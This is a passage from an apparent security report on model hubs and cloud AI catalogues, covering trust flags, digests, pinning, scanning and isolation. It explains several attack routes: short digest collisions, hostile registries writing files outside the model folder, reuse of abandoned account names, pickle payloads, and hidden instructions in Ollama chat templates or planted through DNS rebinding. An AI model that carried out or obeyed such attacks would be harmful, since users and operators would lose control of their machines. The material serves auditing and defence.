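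| None (the default up to PyTorch 2.10, since removed) | Displays a warning, then runs the code anyway |

The setting's name can mislead. With False, the loader prompts the user for confirmation instead of blocking the repository, and the code runs if the user answers yes.

PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, which introduced trust_repo, acknowledged that the loader had previously treated everything users requested as trusted. Older PyTorch documentation said "check" would become the default in version 2.0, but according to PyTorch's release notes, the change came in version 2.11, in March 2026. Siddiq and colleagues credit PyTorch Hub with interactive prompts as of October 2025, but at that time users saw one only if they had set trust_repo to "check" or False themselves. Machines running version 2.10 or earlier still have the weaker default.

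The new default has limits. Nobody is there to answer a prompt when a script runs on a server, so the script's author will probably set trust_repo to True. The trusted list also records repositories rather than versions, so a user who has approved a repository will probably not be asked again after its publisher, or someone who has hijacked the publisher's account, changes the code.

Some publishers are exempt from the prompt. The source code of an earlier version of PyTorch contains a built-in list of trusted GitHub owners: facebookresearch, facebookincubator, pytorch and fairinternal. Most of these names point to Meta, where PyTorch began. Like the iic and damo accounts that ModelScope exempts, these accounts would be especially valuable for an attacker to hijack.

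#### Weights, isolation and pinning

An entry point in approved code can still download weights from any web address, and PyTorch's function for doing so leaves restricted pickle loading and a digest check off by default. The danger is that an attacker could gain control of the place where an honest publisher stores the weights. A malicious publisher does not need to exploit this, since hubconf.py can already run any code.

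When a publisher switches on the digest check, the loader compares the file's digest with the one in its name, such as the 5c106cde in resnet18-5c106cde.pth. Eight characters are enough to catch a damaged download, but they allow only 16⁸ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. An attacker with an ordinary computer could keep making small changes to a harmful file until its digest began with the right eight characters. The loader accepts longer digests, so publishers can prevent this attack by using all 64 characters.

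PyTorch Hub provides no isolation. According to its documentation, two repositories can interfere with each other if they contain packages of the same name, and one Python process cannot load two branches of the same repository. Because models share a process, they can interfere with each other by accident, and a malicious model could do so deliberately.

Pinning is possible but awkward. According to the documentation, users should request a tag or branch, although its description of the ownership check also mentions commits. A more dependable method is to clone the repository with Git, check out a reviewed commit, and load the folder with source="local". This pins the code but not any weights it downloads. The loader also reuses earlier downloads by default, so two colleagues who run the same line on different machines may get different code.

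### OpenMMLab

Developers add models to OpenMMLab by opening a pull request, a proposed change that others can read line by line. A maintainer must review and accept it before publication. The collection is small, and most of its models detect objects in images or handle other vision tasks.

This review makes impersonation much harder, because a stranger with a malicious copy of a well-known model, or an attacker with an ordinary contributor's stolen password, has to get the payload past a maintainer. A stolen maintainer account is more dangerous because the attacker may also be able to approve the change, so an auditor should ask whether each change needs approval from a second person.

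Reviewers can read Python code but not weights. A line-by-line comparison does not show a harmful instruction in a pickle file, so reviewers would need a scanner to find it, and Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanner. Maintainers had also accepted risky code. Bandit flagged four places where OpenMMLab's code opens pickle files, any of which could become dangerous if someone replaced the file.

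OpenMMLab does nothing to contain an approved model's code once a user loads it, so any harmful code that the reviewers missed runs with the user's full privileges. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the lack of warnings to the maintainers having already reviewed the collection. The Transformers trust flag does not protect users here because OpenMMLab has its own loading library.

The value of the review also depends on whether the maintainers still do it. No new repository appeared between October 2022 and September 2025, but they could have been updating existing ones. Before relying on the collection, users can check when the maintainers last accepted a change and published a release, and whether they answer security reports. If the maintainers have stopped, their past reviews still have some value, but nobody will fix flaws found later.

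### What open upload and prior review cost

Open upload lets a university group release a new model the day it is ready, without anyone's approval. But each user then has to judge the code, and most have neither the time nor the training to do that well. With prior review, a few people who know the field judge the code before release. This depends on those reviewers being available, and users have fewer models to choose from and wait longer for them.

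The reviewers' workload depends on what they read. If they read only custom code and spent half an hour on each repository, the 4,898 repositories with custom code that Hugging Face gained in April 2025 would have taken about 2,450 hours, or a month of full-time work for about fifteen people. OpenCSG's peak in August 2024 would have required twelve people.

ModelScope, by contrast, had 3,193 repositories with custom code in total, or fewer than ninety a month over three years. At half an hour each, one part-time reviewer could read them in about 45 hours a month. The true workload would be higher, because uploads have grown, updates need review too, and half an hour may not be enough to find a well-hidden payload. Even at several times this estimate, a small team could do the work, and ModelScope could still publish the other 65,543 models immediately. The number of models alone does not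 explain why a platform of ModelScope's size would leave custom code unreviewed.

Review can also delay urgent repairs. A publisher who discovers a dangerous mistake can replace the file at once on an open platform, but on a reviewed one must wait for a maintainer to approve the correction. If the maintainers are no longer active, users are left with the faulty version.

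## Ollama, Docker Hub and Civitai: models for personal machines

Ollama, Docker Hub and Civitai supply models to people who run them on their own computers. Ollama and Docker Hub offer mainly language models, and Civitai offers image models. Users of these platforms often write no Python, so they rarely see the trust flags that ModelScope and PyTorch Hub users encounter. They have to trust the program that downloads and opens the file. Ollama's program also runs a small server in the background.

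### How an Ollama download works

Ollama served 8.9 million developers in July 2026, according to Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026). It consists of a registry (the online store of models), a client that downloads them and a local server that runs them. When a user types `ollama run gemma3`, four things happen:

1. The client completes the name. The full form is host/namespace/model:tag, and Ollama's source code fills the gaps with registry.ollama.ai, library and latest. The short name becomes `registry.ollama.ai/library/gemma3:latest`.
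2. The client requests the manifest, a short list of the model's parts. Each part is a layer, and the manifest gives its type, size and digest.
3. The client downloads the layers it does not already have, checks each against its digest and stores it under that digest.
4. The local server loads the weights and answers requests from other programs on port 11434.

A simplified manifest looks like this:

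```json
{"layers": [
  {"type": "model",    "digest": "sha256:a41f..."},
  {"type": "template", "digest": "sha256:77c0..."},
  {"type": "params",   "digest": "sha256:e90b..."},
  {"type": "system",   "digest": "sha256:1d52..."}
]}
```

The model layer is usually a GGUF file. The template layer holds the chat template, the params layer holds settings such as how random the answers are, and the system layer holds text that goes before every conversation. The publisher controls all of them. Adding a hidden instruction to the template leaves the model layer's digest unchanged, so a user who compared only the weights would miss it. The commands `ollama show --template` and `ollama show --system`, followed by the model's name, print the template and system text.

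Ollama does not run Python files from a model's repository, which removes the danger of custom code. Hidden instructions in templates are still a danger, and a greater one now that Ollama also starts coding agents, which can run commands on the user's machine. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), which covers versions up to 0.40.17 of November 2026, lists commands that connect Claude Code, OpenCode and Kimi Code to models served by Ollama.

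### What a digest proves

Ollama's digests use SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. Write H for this function, f for a downloaded layer and d for the digest in the manifest. The client accepts the layer if

H(f) = d

If a faulty connection changes even one character of the file, its digest no longer matches the expected one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same full digest, so a match is strong evidence that the file arrived intact.

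A matching digest is not evidence of who made the file, because whoever writes the manifest also chooses the digest d. An attacker who has hijacked a publisher's account or runs the registry can supply a harmful layer f′ and list its digest, d′ = H(f′), in the manifest. The client computes H(f′), finds that it equals d′, and accepts the layer.

The digest is more useful when it comes from a separate source. For example, a company that records a model's digest during testing in March can check in June whether the name still leads to the same files. It should record all 64 characters, which the local server's list of models provides. The command `ollama list` shows only the first twelve, which are open to the same trial-and-error attack as PyTorch Hub's eight-character digests. At ten billion tries a second, matching twelve characters would take about eight hours.

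Pinning a model to an exact version is harder than on Hugging Face. The name format that Mintlify documents ends with a tag, which is only a label, and has no place for a digest. Users who need one exact version can keep their own copy or compare the full digest after every download.

### The official library and user uploads

Ollama packages the models in its official library itself and gives them names without a username, such as `gemma3`. Models from everyone else include a username, as in `myuser/mymodel`. A user who runs `gemma3` is therefore trusting Ollama to have converted Google's model faithfully.

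Becoming a publisher on Ollama takes a few minutes. As of May 2026, Ollama's *Importing a Model* tells users to sign up, choose a username, add a public key to the account and push the model. Other people can run it as soon as the upload finishes. KodeKloud's *Uploading Custom Models* adds that the account holder must verify an email address. This proves that the holder controls the mailbox, but it is little evidence that an account named after a university belongs to that university.

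The registry uses the public key to check that an upload comes from a machine the account holder has authorised. This does not add a signature to the model that downloaders can check. Anyone who steals the matching private key from a publisher's computer can upload under the publisher's name.

| Safeguard | What the sources describe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Control of uploads | An account, an email address and a key | Documented |
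| Publisher verification beyond email | No mention | Not documented |
| File formats | GGUF and safetensors | Documented |
| Scanning of uploads | No mention | Not documented |
| Model signing | No mention | Not documented |

These entries are based on the import guide of May 2026, the KodeKloud tutorial and the release notes from 29 October to 21 November 2026. The format rule offers real protection because it leaves out pickle. An auditor should still test it by trying to import a harmless pickle file, since the software may accept formats other than the two the guide recommends.

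Ollama may scan uploads without documenting it, but harmful ones do get through. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the registry held a mirror of one of the malicious Hugging Face models identified in Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

### Downloads from other registries

The host part of an Ollama model's name can point to any server. In *500 Internal Server Error with Ollama*, a forum user describes trying to run a model with a command from a menu on its Hugging Face page. The model's name began with `hf.co`, which tells Ollama to fetch it from Hugging Face. The model downloaded but failed to load. Ollama stored the file under its digest in the same folder it uses for models downloaded from Ollama itself.

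Ollama's client can download from other registries, so people can reach far more models than Ollama's own registry holds, and a company can run a private registry for models it has approved. However, whatever safeguards Ollama has cover only part of what its client downloads. For a model from `hf.co`, the relevant scans and badges are Hugging Face's, and the person typing the command may never see them.

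Ollama's client expects an encrypted connection. Its older source code includes an error for plain HTTP addresses, which users can bypass only by switching on an "insecure" option. Encryption keeps outsiders from altering a download in transit, but a malicious registry can encrypt its connections too. If strangers can send commands to the local server, they can also switch on the insecure option themselves.

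### Malware that posed as a registry

In November 2026, attackers used this freedom to install cryptocurrency miners, programs that use the victim's processor and electricity to earn money for someone else. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) examines the malware behind the attack, a Linux backdoor named the sentinel in its own code. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the analysis and wrote it up while working as an agent.

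The sentinel mainly keeps other malware running on machines that attackers have already entered. It hides under a name similar to that of a running process and sets up five ways to restart. It finds its control server by reading a short poem on a public website, where each line encodes one number of the server's address. Builds seen since mid-November can also pose as a model registry and offer a fake model to exposed Ollama servers. The model's file names point outside Ollama's model folder, so the download places a mining library elsewhere on the machine.

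The attack exploits the digest, which Ollama uses both to check a layer and to name the file that holds it. A genuine digest is 64 harmless characters, but the registry supplies it as text, so a hostile registry can send the path of another folder instead. If the client does not check the format before it writes the file, an attacker who controls the registry can choose where the file goes.

Ollama has had this kind of flaw at least three times:

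| Flaw | Affected versions | Where the weakness was |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-37032 | Before 0.1.34 | The client did not check that a digest had the right form |
| CVE-2026-7020 | Up to 0.20.2 | A component that transfers image models |
| CVE-2026-103663 | Before 0.35.0 | The function that downloads models |

Tenable's *CVE-2024-37032* describes the oldest of these flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7020* (2026) rates the flaw in the image component as low in severity and hard to exploit, and reports that Ollama did not respond when contacted. The flaw fixed in 0.35.0 is much more serious. Torres's *Ollama Ollama* (2026) reports that it could let a stranger without a password place a program on the machine that would run at the next restart, with full administrator rights in many Docker installations. Rogue Authority's description of the fake models closely fits this flaw.

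By late November the current version was 0.40.17, so anyone who had kept Ollama up to date already had the fix. Ollama's *Security*, the project's policy as of version 0.9.0, advises users to update regularly. Updating does not protect against flaws that have not been patched. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a bug in the download code that lets an attacker crash the program. The organisation reported the bug in May 2025 and published it in July 2026, when it was still unpatched.

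A scanner on Ollama's registry could not have caught the fake model because it never passed through the registry. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* covers a mining botnet called PoeLLM that also uses verse to find its servers. This striking similarity does not establish that the two are the same operation, so the more than 3,400 infected servers may not be the sentinel's victims.

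### What Rapid7 found on exposed servers

The fake registry needed Ollama servers that would take orders from strangers, and there are thousands. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet for them and read the list of models on each. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often carry strangers' traces"), reports that 4,209 of 7,675 exposed servers, or 54.8%, showed signs of outside access. The signs were in the models' names:

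| Sign in the list of models | Servers | Share of all exposed servers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Markers such as "zzvitals-beacon" | 3,091 | 40.3% |
| A model pulled from a bare IP address | 1,817 | 23.7% |
| A model from a free tunnel or throwaway registry | 1,721 | 22.4% |
| Names of well-known commercial models, probably small models renamed | 1,190 | 15.5% |
| Encoded paths to files on the server | 55 | 0.7% |

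A server can appear in several rows. A bare IP address is a number such as 192.0.2.1 with no domain name, and reputable registries have domain names. When a server pulls a model from an attacker's address, the attacker learns that the server accepts commands and can make outbound connections. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a campaign that sent crafted registry addresses to AI servers for this purpose. Some of the markers Rapid7 found from June were still there in November, which suggests that many owners never look at their list of models.

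Model names are only indirect evidence of a break-in. An owner could have pulled a model from a company registry that has only an IP address, and security researchers who probe open servers may leave markers that look like an attacker's, so not all 1,817 servers necessarily had intruders. Intruders can also delete the models they add, so a list with no suspicious names doesn't rule out a break-in. The file paths on 55 servers show that somebody wanted files including password files, cloud settings and, on ten servers, the private key that Ollama uses to identify the machine, but they don't show that anyone got them. If someone did get a publisher's key, the break-in could spread from one badly configured server to everyone who downloads that publisher's models.

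Estimates of the number of exposed servers differ widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 in February. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the scanning company Censys, found about 175,000 hosts in 130 countries. The totals depend on how long each team watched and what it counted as an exposed server, so Rapid7's lower number in November does not mean the problem is shrinking.

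Intruders can also cost an owner money. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed in, a stranger may be able to use those models through the owner's account. Rapid7 did not send requests to any models, so it does not know how many servers were signed in.

### The operator's mistake and the registry's gaps

By default, Ollama's server accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The internet cannot reach it unless someone changes a setting or opens a port. But the server requires no password, so once it is exposed, anyone can list, use, copy, add and delete models. LeakIX reports that the maintainers do not plan to add a login. That is arguably reasonable, since a program that only one computer can reach hardly needs one, and operators who want remote access can put it behind a VPN or a login page.

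That argument assumes operators know when they have opened the port, and some probably don't. Ollama's example command for Docker, a system that runs programs in separate containers, includes `-p 11434:11434`. Cornelißen points out that this makes the port reachable from other machines by default. A rule in ufw, a common Linux firewall, does not close it, because Docker routes traffic around the firewall. Someone could copy the official command, switch on a firewall and still have an open server, so the people who wrote the example share the blame. The safer form is `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434`.

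Even a server that only the local network can reach is not always safe. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in how NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running AI agents, set up Ollama on Windows. A malicious webpage could use DNS rebinding, in which a web address leads first to the attacker's site and then to the victim's own machine. The page could then send commands to Ollama through the browser and plant lasting instructions in the user's model.

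It helps to ask which change would have stopped each kind of harm:

| Harm | Closing the port | Better checks on Ollama's registry |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger makes a server pull a model from a bare IP address | Stops it | No effect |
| A fake registry plants a miner through an exposed server | Stops it | No effect |
| A webpage alters a local model | May not stop it | No effect |
| A user downloads a harmful model from Ollama's registry | No effect | Could stop it |

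Rapid7's figures therefore describe exposed servers and provide almost no evidence about how safe the models on Ollama's registry are. A rule requiring Ollama to verify publishers would not make any of the 1,817 servers more secure.

Neither column covers two gaps in the client itself. It accepts models from any address, and it has repeatedly accepted digest strings without checking them enough. Operators can limit the first problem by letting the server connect only to the registries they need, as Cornelißen recommends. An attacker who reaches the server could still send commands, but a download from an unapproved address would fail. Anyone who finds an unexplained model should treat the server as compromised. Deleting the model is not enough, so the owner should disconnect the machine, save the evidence, replace every password and key it held, and reinstall it.

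### Docker Hub

Docker Hub became popular as a store for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Since 2025 Docker has also used it to distribute AI models for use with Docker Model Runner. Docker and Ollama work alike. Ollama's founders sold their first company to Docker in 2015 and went on to build Docker Desktop.

Docker packages models as artifacts under OCI, the open standard for container images. Each artifact has a manifest, layers and SHA-256 digests, as an Ollama model does, and the weights are typically a GGUF file. Container tools can request an image by its digest, as `name@sha256:...`. An auditor should check whether Model Runner accepts the same form for models, because this would let Docker's users pin an exact version, which Ollama's name format does not allow.

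Short names resolve to the `ai` namespace, which Docker runs, so `smollm2` means the same as `ai/smollm2` or `docker.io/ai/smollm2`. Users rely on Docker to package other organisations' models correctly, just as they rely on Ollama for the models in its library. The names of models from other accounts include the account's name.

As of 2025, Docker Hub had three badges, all of which predate its models. Docker Official Image marks container images that Docker reviews, Verified Publisher marks a commercial organisation whose identity Docker has checked, and Sponsored OSS marks an open-source project that Docker supports. Verified Publisher is the informative badge for someone choosing a model, because it makes impersonating a company harder. Like Hugging Face's badge, it covers the account and not the files.

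Docker Content Trust, Docker's older system for signed images, took effect only if users switched it on, and in 2025 Docker began to retire it for its official images. Publishers can still sign an OCI artifact with independent tools such as Cosign, and the registry can store the signature beside the model. The signature protects users only if Model Runner, or another program on the user's side, rejects models without a valid one. A tester can check this by publishing a harmless signed model, replacing it with an unsigned version under the same tag and pulling it again. If the second version downloads without a warning or error, signing is available but not enforced.

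Users may also wrongly assume from the name "Docker" that a model runs in an isolated container. When Docker Model Runner launched on Macs in 2025, it ran models directly on the host machine so that it could use the graphics processor. Users should check where their own version runs the model.

### Civitai

Civitai is a hub for image-generation models, many of them made by hobbyists. Uploads include checkpoints, which are complete models, and LoRAs, which are small files that adjust an existing model to draw a particular style or character. An enthusiast may collect dozens of LoRAs from different strangers and has to trust each file.

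Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents an operation that runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on a model file. This shows that Civitai has the scanner working in its systems, but not whether it scans every upload or finishes before other people can download the file. ClamAV mainly compares files with signatures of known malware, so it can catch a familiar Windows trojan but is less likely to recognise a newly written pickle payload. Platforms need a dedicated pickle scanner for that.

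As of 2025, Civitai ran both. Its public API returned a virus result and a pickle result for each file, with the time of the scan, and each result could be Pending, Success, Danger or Error. It also labelled the format as SafeTensor, PickleTensor or Other, which means that the site accepted pickle files. A program that downloads from Civitai can use these fields as a filter:

accept = (format is SafeTensor) and (virus result is Success) and (pickle result is Success)

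A file marked Pending deserves as much caution as one marked Error, because a scanner has cleared neither. People who download through the website need the same information on the model's page. An auditor should note whether a Danger result blocks the download there or only adds a warning.

Civitai lists each model under a username, often a pseudonym, and some artists may have good reasons not to give a legal name. The platform could still protect their followers from impersonators by preventing anyone else from using a deleted or very similar name. An auditor could check whether Civitai does this by trying to open two test accounts with nearly identical names and asking the company what happens to the names of closed accounts.

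#### Opening the files in local image tools

Most Civitai users open their downloads in a program such as ComfyUI or AUTOMATIC1111's Stable Diffusion web UI. Whether a download can run code there depends mainly on its format. A safetensors file contains no code for the program to run. Both programs choose how to read a file by its extension, so a pickle file renamed to end in .safetensors should fail to open without running its instructions.

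Checkpoints that end in .ckpt or .pt are usually pickle files, which the tool loads with PyTorch. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default restricted what a pickle can do while loading. But many image tools include their own copy of PyTorch, and people often go years without updating a working installation for fear of breaking their add-ons. On an older copy, a harmful checkpoint can run its code as soon as the user selects it. The web UI has its own check for dangerous pickles, but a launch option turns it off, and users who run into an error sometimes see that option recommended as a fix.

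Add-ons can undo the benefit of choosing safetensors. ComfyUI users build images with workflows, which are diagrams of connected steps, and share them as text files. A workflow may need custom nodes, which are Python programs written by other people that run with the user's full privileges. Someone who downloads a safe LoRA may then install unfamiliar nodes to reproduce its sample picture, adding unreviewed code that a pickle scanner doesn't check.

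## Cloud model catalogues and hosted inference

Microsoft, Google and Amazon run model catalogues for their cloud customers. When a customer picks a model, the cloud company starts it in a container on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to a web address called an endpoint. A malicious model in the container has no direct access to the customer's laptop, but it can still do damage if the container can reach the internet or holds credentials for the customer's cloud account.

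Microsoft's and Google's catalogues each include models the company selected and models it passes through from Hugging Face. Both kinds can appear in the same search results, although the safeguards behind them differ. Azure AI Foundry was recently renamed Microsoft Foundry, and Vertex AI became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

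### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft hosts, tests and supports the models it sells under its own terms. According to Microsoft's description of the catalogue, most of the more than 1,900 models come from partners and community contributors, who typically validate and support the models themselves. Microsoft lists models from Anthropic and Hugging Face among those it has not evaluated against its responsible AI standards.

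In March 2025, Microsoft said it also scanned its "highest-visibility" models before release for malware, known vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering. A model's card in the catalogue shows whether it has been scanned. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer did the scanning, but Dang, a HiddenLayer executive, noted that it did not cover models imported directly from Hugging Face. For its Hugging Face collection, Microsoft (2025) relied on Hugging Face's own scans.

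Hugging Face models can reach a Foundry customer in two ways. In the older arrangement, Hugging Face manages the list of models and Azure stores no weights, so the customer's endpoint downloads them from Hugging Face during deployment. Microsoft's *Deploy models from HuggingFace hub to Azure Machine Learning online endpoints* describes this collection as limited to models with safetensors weights and no custom code. Deploying a model that needs custom code fails with a trust_remote_code error.

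The newer arrangement, managed compute, was in public preview as of June 2026, and Microsoft did not recommend it for production. Microsoft downloads a model's weights once, checks them against the published model card and stores them in Azure. It also builds, scans and signs the containers and patches them automatically, so customers don't have to keep up with known loader flaws themselves.

Microsoft and Hugging Face describe the managed compute rules slightly differently. Microsoft says in its documentation that it excludes or repairs any model that would need custom code. In a July article on the same collection, Hugging Face (2026) says such code is allowed if someone has "rigorously reviewed" it. Both describe the collection as safetensors only but list llama.cpp as the software for running GGUF models. An auditor should ask which GGUF models are offered and whether anyone compares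 their chat templates with the originals, since neither description mentions templates.

Microsoft lets customers allow a container all outbound traffic or only traffic to approved addresses. Managed compute does not need to contact Hugging Face, so it works on a closed network. The older arrangement needs access to huggingface.co, docker.io and three other addresses, which Microsoft listed in June 2025. Access to huggingface.co could also let a malicious model send data out, because anyone can open an account there. In June 2025, language models that Microsoft sold itself also required a restricted network to allow public package sites such as pypi.org, because they installed extra software when they started.

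Microsoft explains that for gated models, which require the publisher's permission, the customer stores an additional credential in the cloud, a Hugging Face access token for the endpoint to use. It is safer to use a token that can only read that model, in case the container is malicious.

Customers can also upload their own models. Microsoft's *AI model security* describes an optional scan of these uploads, in preview, that covers pickle, safetensors, GGUF and about a dozen other formats. It runs once a week and cannot handle files larger than 10 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up about 14 GB, so it would go unscanned unless the publisher had split it into smaller files. The scan also does not support workspaces that use a private link, which keeps traffic off the public internet. Developers can start a scan themselves before release instead of waiting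 up to a week.

### Google's Model Garden

Google automatically adds the most popular Hugging Face models to its Model Garden catalogue and generates the settings for running them. According to Google Cloud's December 2025 documentation, a "supported" model has passed a test and can run on Vertex AI. Google does not guarantee that the model is free of malicious code.

The weights of models from featured partners are scanned. For Hugging Face models, Google relies on Hugging Face and its outside scanner to look for malware, pickle files, leaked secrets and Keras Lambda layers, which can hold Python code. Scanning for pickle files and Lambda layers suggests that Google does not limit the catalogue to safetensors. As of August 2026, Google Cloud blocks models that these scans find unsafe. If a model is suspicious or could run remote code, the catalogue displays a warning but still lets customers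 deploy it.

Google's rule is looser than Microsoft's. Customers can use legitimate models that need custom code, but they have to judge the code themselves. A company that wants stricter control can set an organisation policy that allows only models it has vetted.

The container's network needs depend on where the model weights are stored. Google Cloud's ready-made container for language models can download the weights from Hugging Face or from the customer's own cloud storage. A company that uses its own storage can keep an approved copy and does not depend on Hugging Face each time the model starts.

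The container also holds cloud credentials. According to Google Cloud, containers that serve customers' own models have default access to cloud resources, which customers can replace by assigning their own service account. In the upload hijack that Google fixed in April 2026, Hadad found that the default access let the container's token read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and list the names of the customer's datasets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The two fixes Hadad describes changed how the upload software names and checks storage, but neither reduced the token's permissions. An auditor should therefore test separately what the token can access.

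### Amazon SageMaker JumpStart and Bedrock

JumpStart is Amazon's catalogue of ready-to-run models. As of 2025, Amazon chose which models to include and kept copies of open models' files in its own storage. Customers could also bypass JumpStart by giving a ready-made Hugging Face container the name of a model on the hub, which the container downloaded when it started. Amazon's selection did not protect customers who loaded models this way.

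SageMaker, the service behind JumpStart, has a network isolation setting that blocks a container's outbound connections and withholds Amazon credentials from it. As of 2025, the setting was generally off by default. Without isolation, the container can use whatever role the customer assigned to it and can usually reach the internet. Amazon required isolation for models sold through its marketplace, but the setting varied among JumpStart's open models. Customers can check a model's setting with SageMaker's DescribeModel command, which returns EnableNetworkIsolation as true or false.

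Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models without managing servers, lets customers import their own models. As of 2025, it accepted safetensors weights with the usual configuration and tokenizer files, and only for architectures on Amazon's list, such as Llama and Mistral. Amazon's own software supplies the code for these architectures, so the service should not need to run a publisher's Python files. The tokenizer files can still contain an altered chat template, and customers are responsible for establishing where the files came from. Buyers should ask Amazon in writing what malware scanning it does on both services.

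The table compares the routes by which an outside model can reach a customer's endpoint:

| | Foundry, older arrangement | Foundry, managed compute | Model Garden, Hugging Face models | JumpStart | Bedrock import |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of information | June 2025 | June and July 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Who selects the models | Hugging Face | Microsoft, with Hugging Face | Google, automatically by popularity | Amazon | The customer |
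| Security checks | Hugging Face's scans | Microsoft's inspection for custom code | Hugging Face's scans | Unclear | Unclear |
| Formats | Safetensors | Safetensors, possibly GGUF | Probably includes pickle | Unclear | Safetensors |
| Custom code | Refused | Excluded or repaired, perhaps with reviewed exceptions | Allowed with a warning | Unclear | Not needed |
| Source of the weights | Hugging Face, at deployment | Microsoft's copy | Hugging Face or the customer's copy | Amazon's copy | The customer's copy |

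### How model namespace reuse reached the catalogues

The source of a model's weights matters because the model's name can pass to a new owner. In September 2025, Unit 42 described how a stranger could take over the name of a deleted Hugging Face account, along with the addresses of that account's models.

In Unit 42's invented example, a dental company called DentalAI deletes its account, and a stranger registers the name and uploads a new `DentalAI/toothfAIry`. Users may notice the deletion because they get a "not found" error until someone registers the name again. A transfer is harder to spot. If another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users can leave their code as it is. If a stranger then registers DentalAI and recreates the model, the old address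 leads to the stranger's files instead, with no interruption to alert users.

The cloud catalogues had the same problem because they referred to some models by name alone. Unit 42 found models that Google still listed as verified for deployment even though their publishers' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing test code, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code gave them access to the model's serving container, which had limited scope within Google's cloud. A similar test on Azure gave them the endpoint's permissions and, through these, initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They later removed the test code from both models.

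The Azure result seems to conflict with Microsoft's rule that Hugging Face models must use safetensors and must not require custom code. Microsoft may have introduced the rule later, or it may have checked models when it listed them but not the files that the endpoint later downloaded. An auditor can test the second explanation by changing a harmless model's files after it enters the catalogue.

Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher accounts no longer exist, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. The scans could miss a deleted account if someone else registers its name before the next scan. Google could close this gap by recording the commit hash of the version it tested and deploying only that version.

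Unit 42 also informed Microsoft but does not mention a fix on Azure. Managed compute, which came later, should prevent this kind of swap once Microsoft has stored its copy of the weights. Microsoft does not present managed compute as a response to Unit 42's findings, and customers who still use the older arrangement are not protected by it.

Customers can protect themselves by pinning the model to a commit hash. A stranger's new repository does not contain the old commit, so the request fails. This interrupts the service, but that is much better than running the stranger's code. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy in storage the customer controls.

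The flaw also affected Kaggle, Google's data science site, which offered thousands of models from Hugging Face, including several with names that a stranger could register. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects with the same weakness. Some of the names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, which developers can easily overlook when checking their code.

### Hosted inference and the risk to other customers

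With hosted inference, the platform runs the model and customers send it requests. A malicious model does not run on the user's machine, but it may share infrastructure with other customers' workloads. If the platform does not separate customers properly, the model's publisher could read their prompts and results or steal their private models.

Replicate, a hosted inference service, had a security flaw in January 2024. Developers package models for Replicate with an open-source tool called Cog, and the resulting container can run any code its publisher includes. Researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a malicious container and ran code on Replicate's infrastructure. This could have given them access to all customers' prompts and results, according to a Wiz statement in an article republished by Vulners. CyberMaterial's *Flaw in Replicate AI Exposes Data* (2024) adds that customers'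 private models were at risk.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post on Replicate's blog, nickstenning explained that the flaw arose because model containers shared network space with other parts of the system, whose traffic was not encrypted. Replicate fixed it within 24 hours by encrypting all internal traffic and removing some of the containers' network privileges. Publishers could still upload containers with their own code, but that code could no longer read the internal traffic. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced in November 2025 that it was buying Replicate and would keep it as a separate brand, so Cloudflare is now the company to ask about how the service isolates customers.

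Encrypting traffic is not enough if code can escape from its container to the machine underneath. In 2024, Wiz found a flaw that allowed this in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. Wiz warned that the risk was higher for any service that runs other people's models or container images. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, described how Wiz had used it to break into more than ten cloud providers. They compared three of them:

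| Service | What the researchers could reach after escaping the container |
|---|---|
| Azure Container Instances | No other customers' data |
| Replicate | Limited data, and Replicate detected the activity |
| DigitalOcean (Paperspace) | All customers' models, secrets and source code |

The same flaw did far more damage at DigitalOcean than at Azure, so the outcome depended on what other barriers each provider had behind the container. Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) conclude in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* that a container should never be the only barrier, and recommend adding stronger isolation such as virtual machines. A buyer comparing hosted services should therefore ask what separates customers if a container fails, not just whether each model runs in its own container.

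A provider can also restrict whose code it runs. Exoscale, a European cloud company, allows custom code on its inference service only from approved Hugging Face organisations, including Mistral AI, Nvidia and Qwen. An attacker who hijacked an approved account could still get code onto the service unless Exoscale also pinned the version it had reviewed.

### What a catalogue adds and what it inherits

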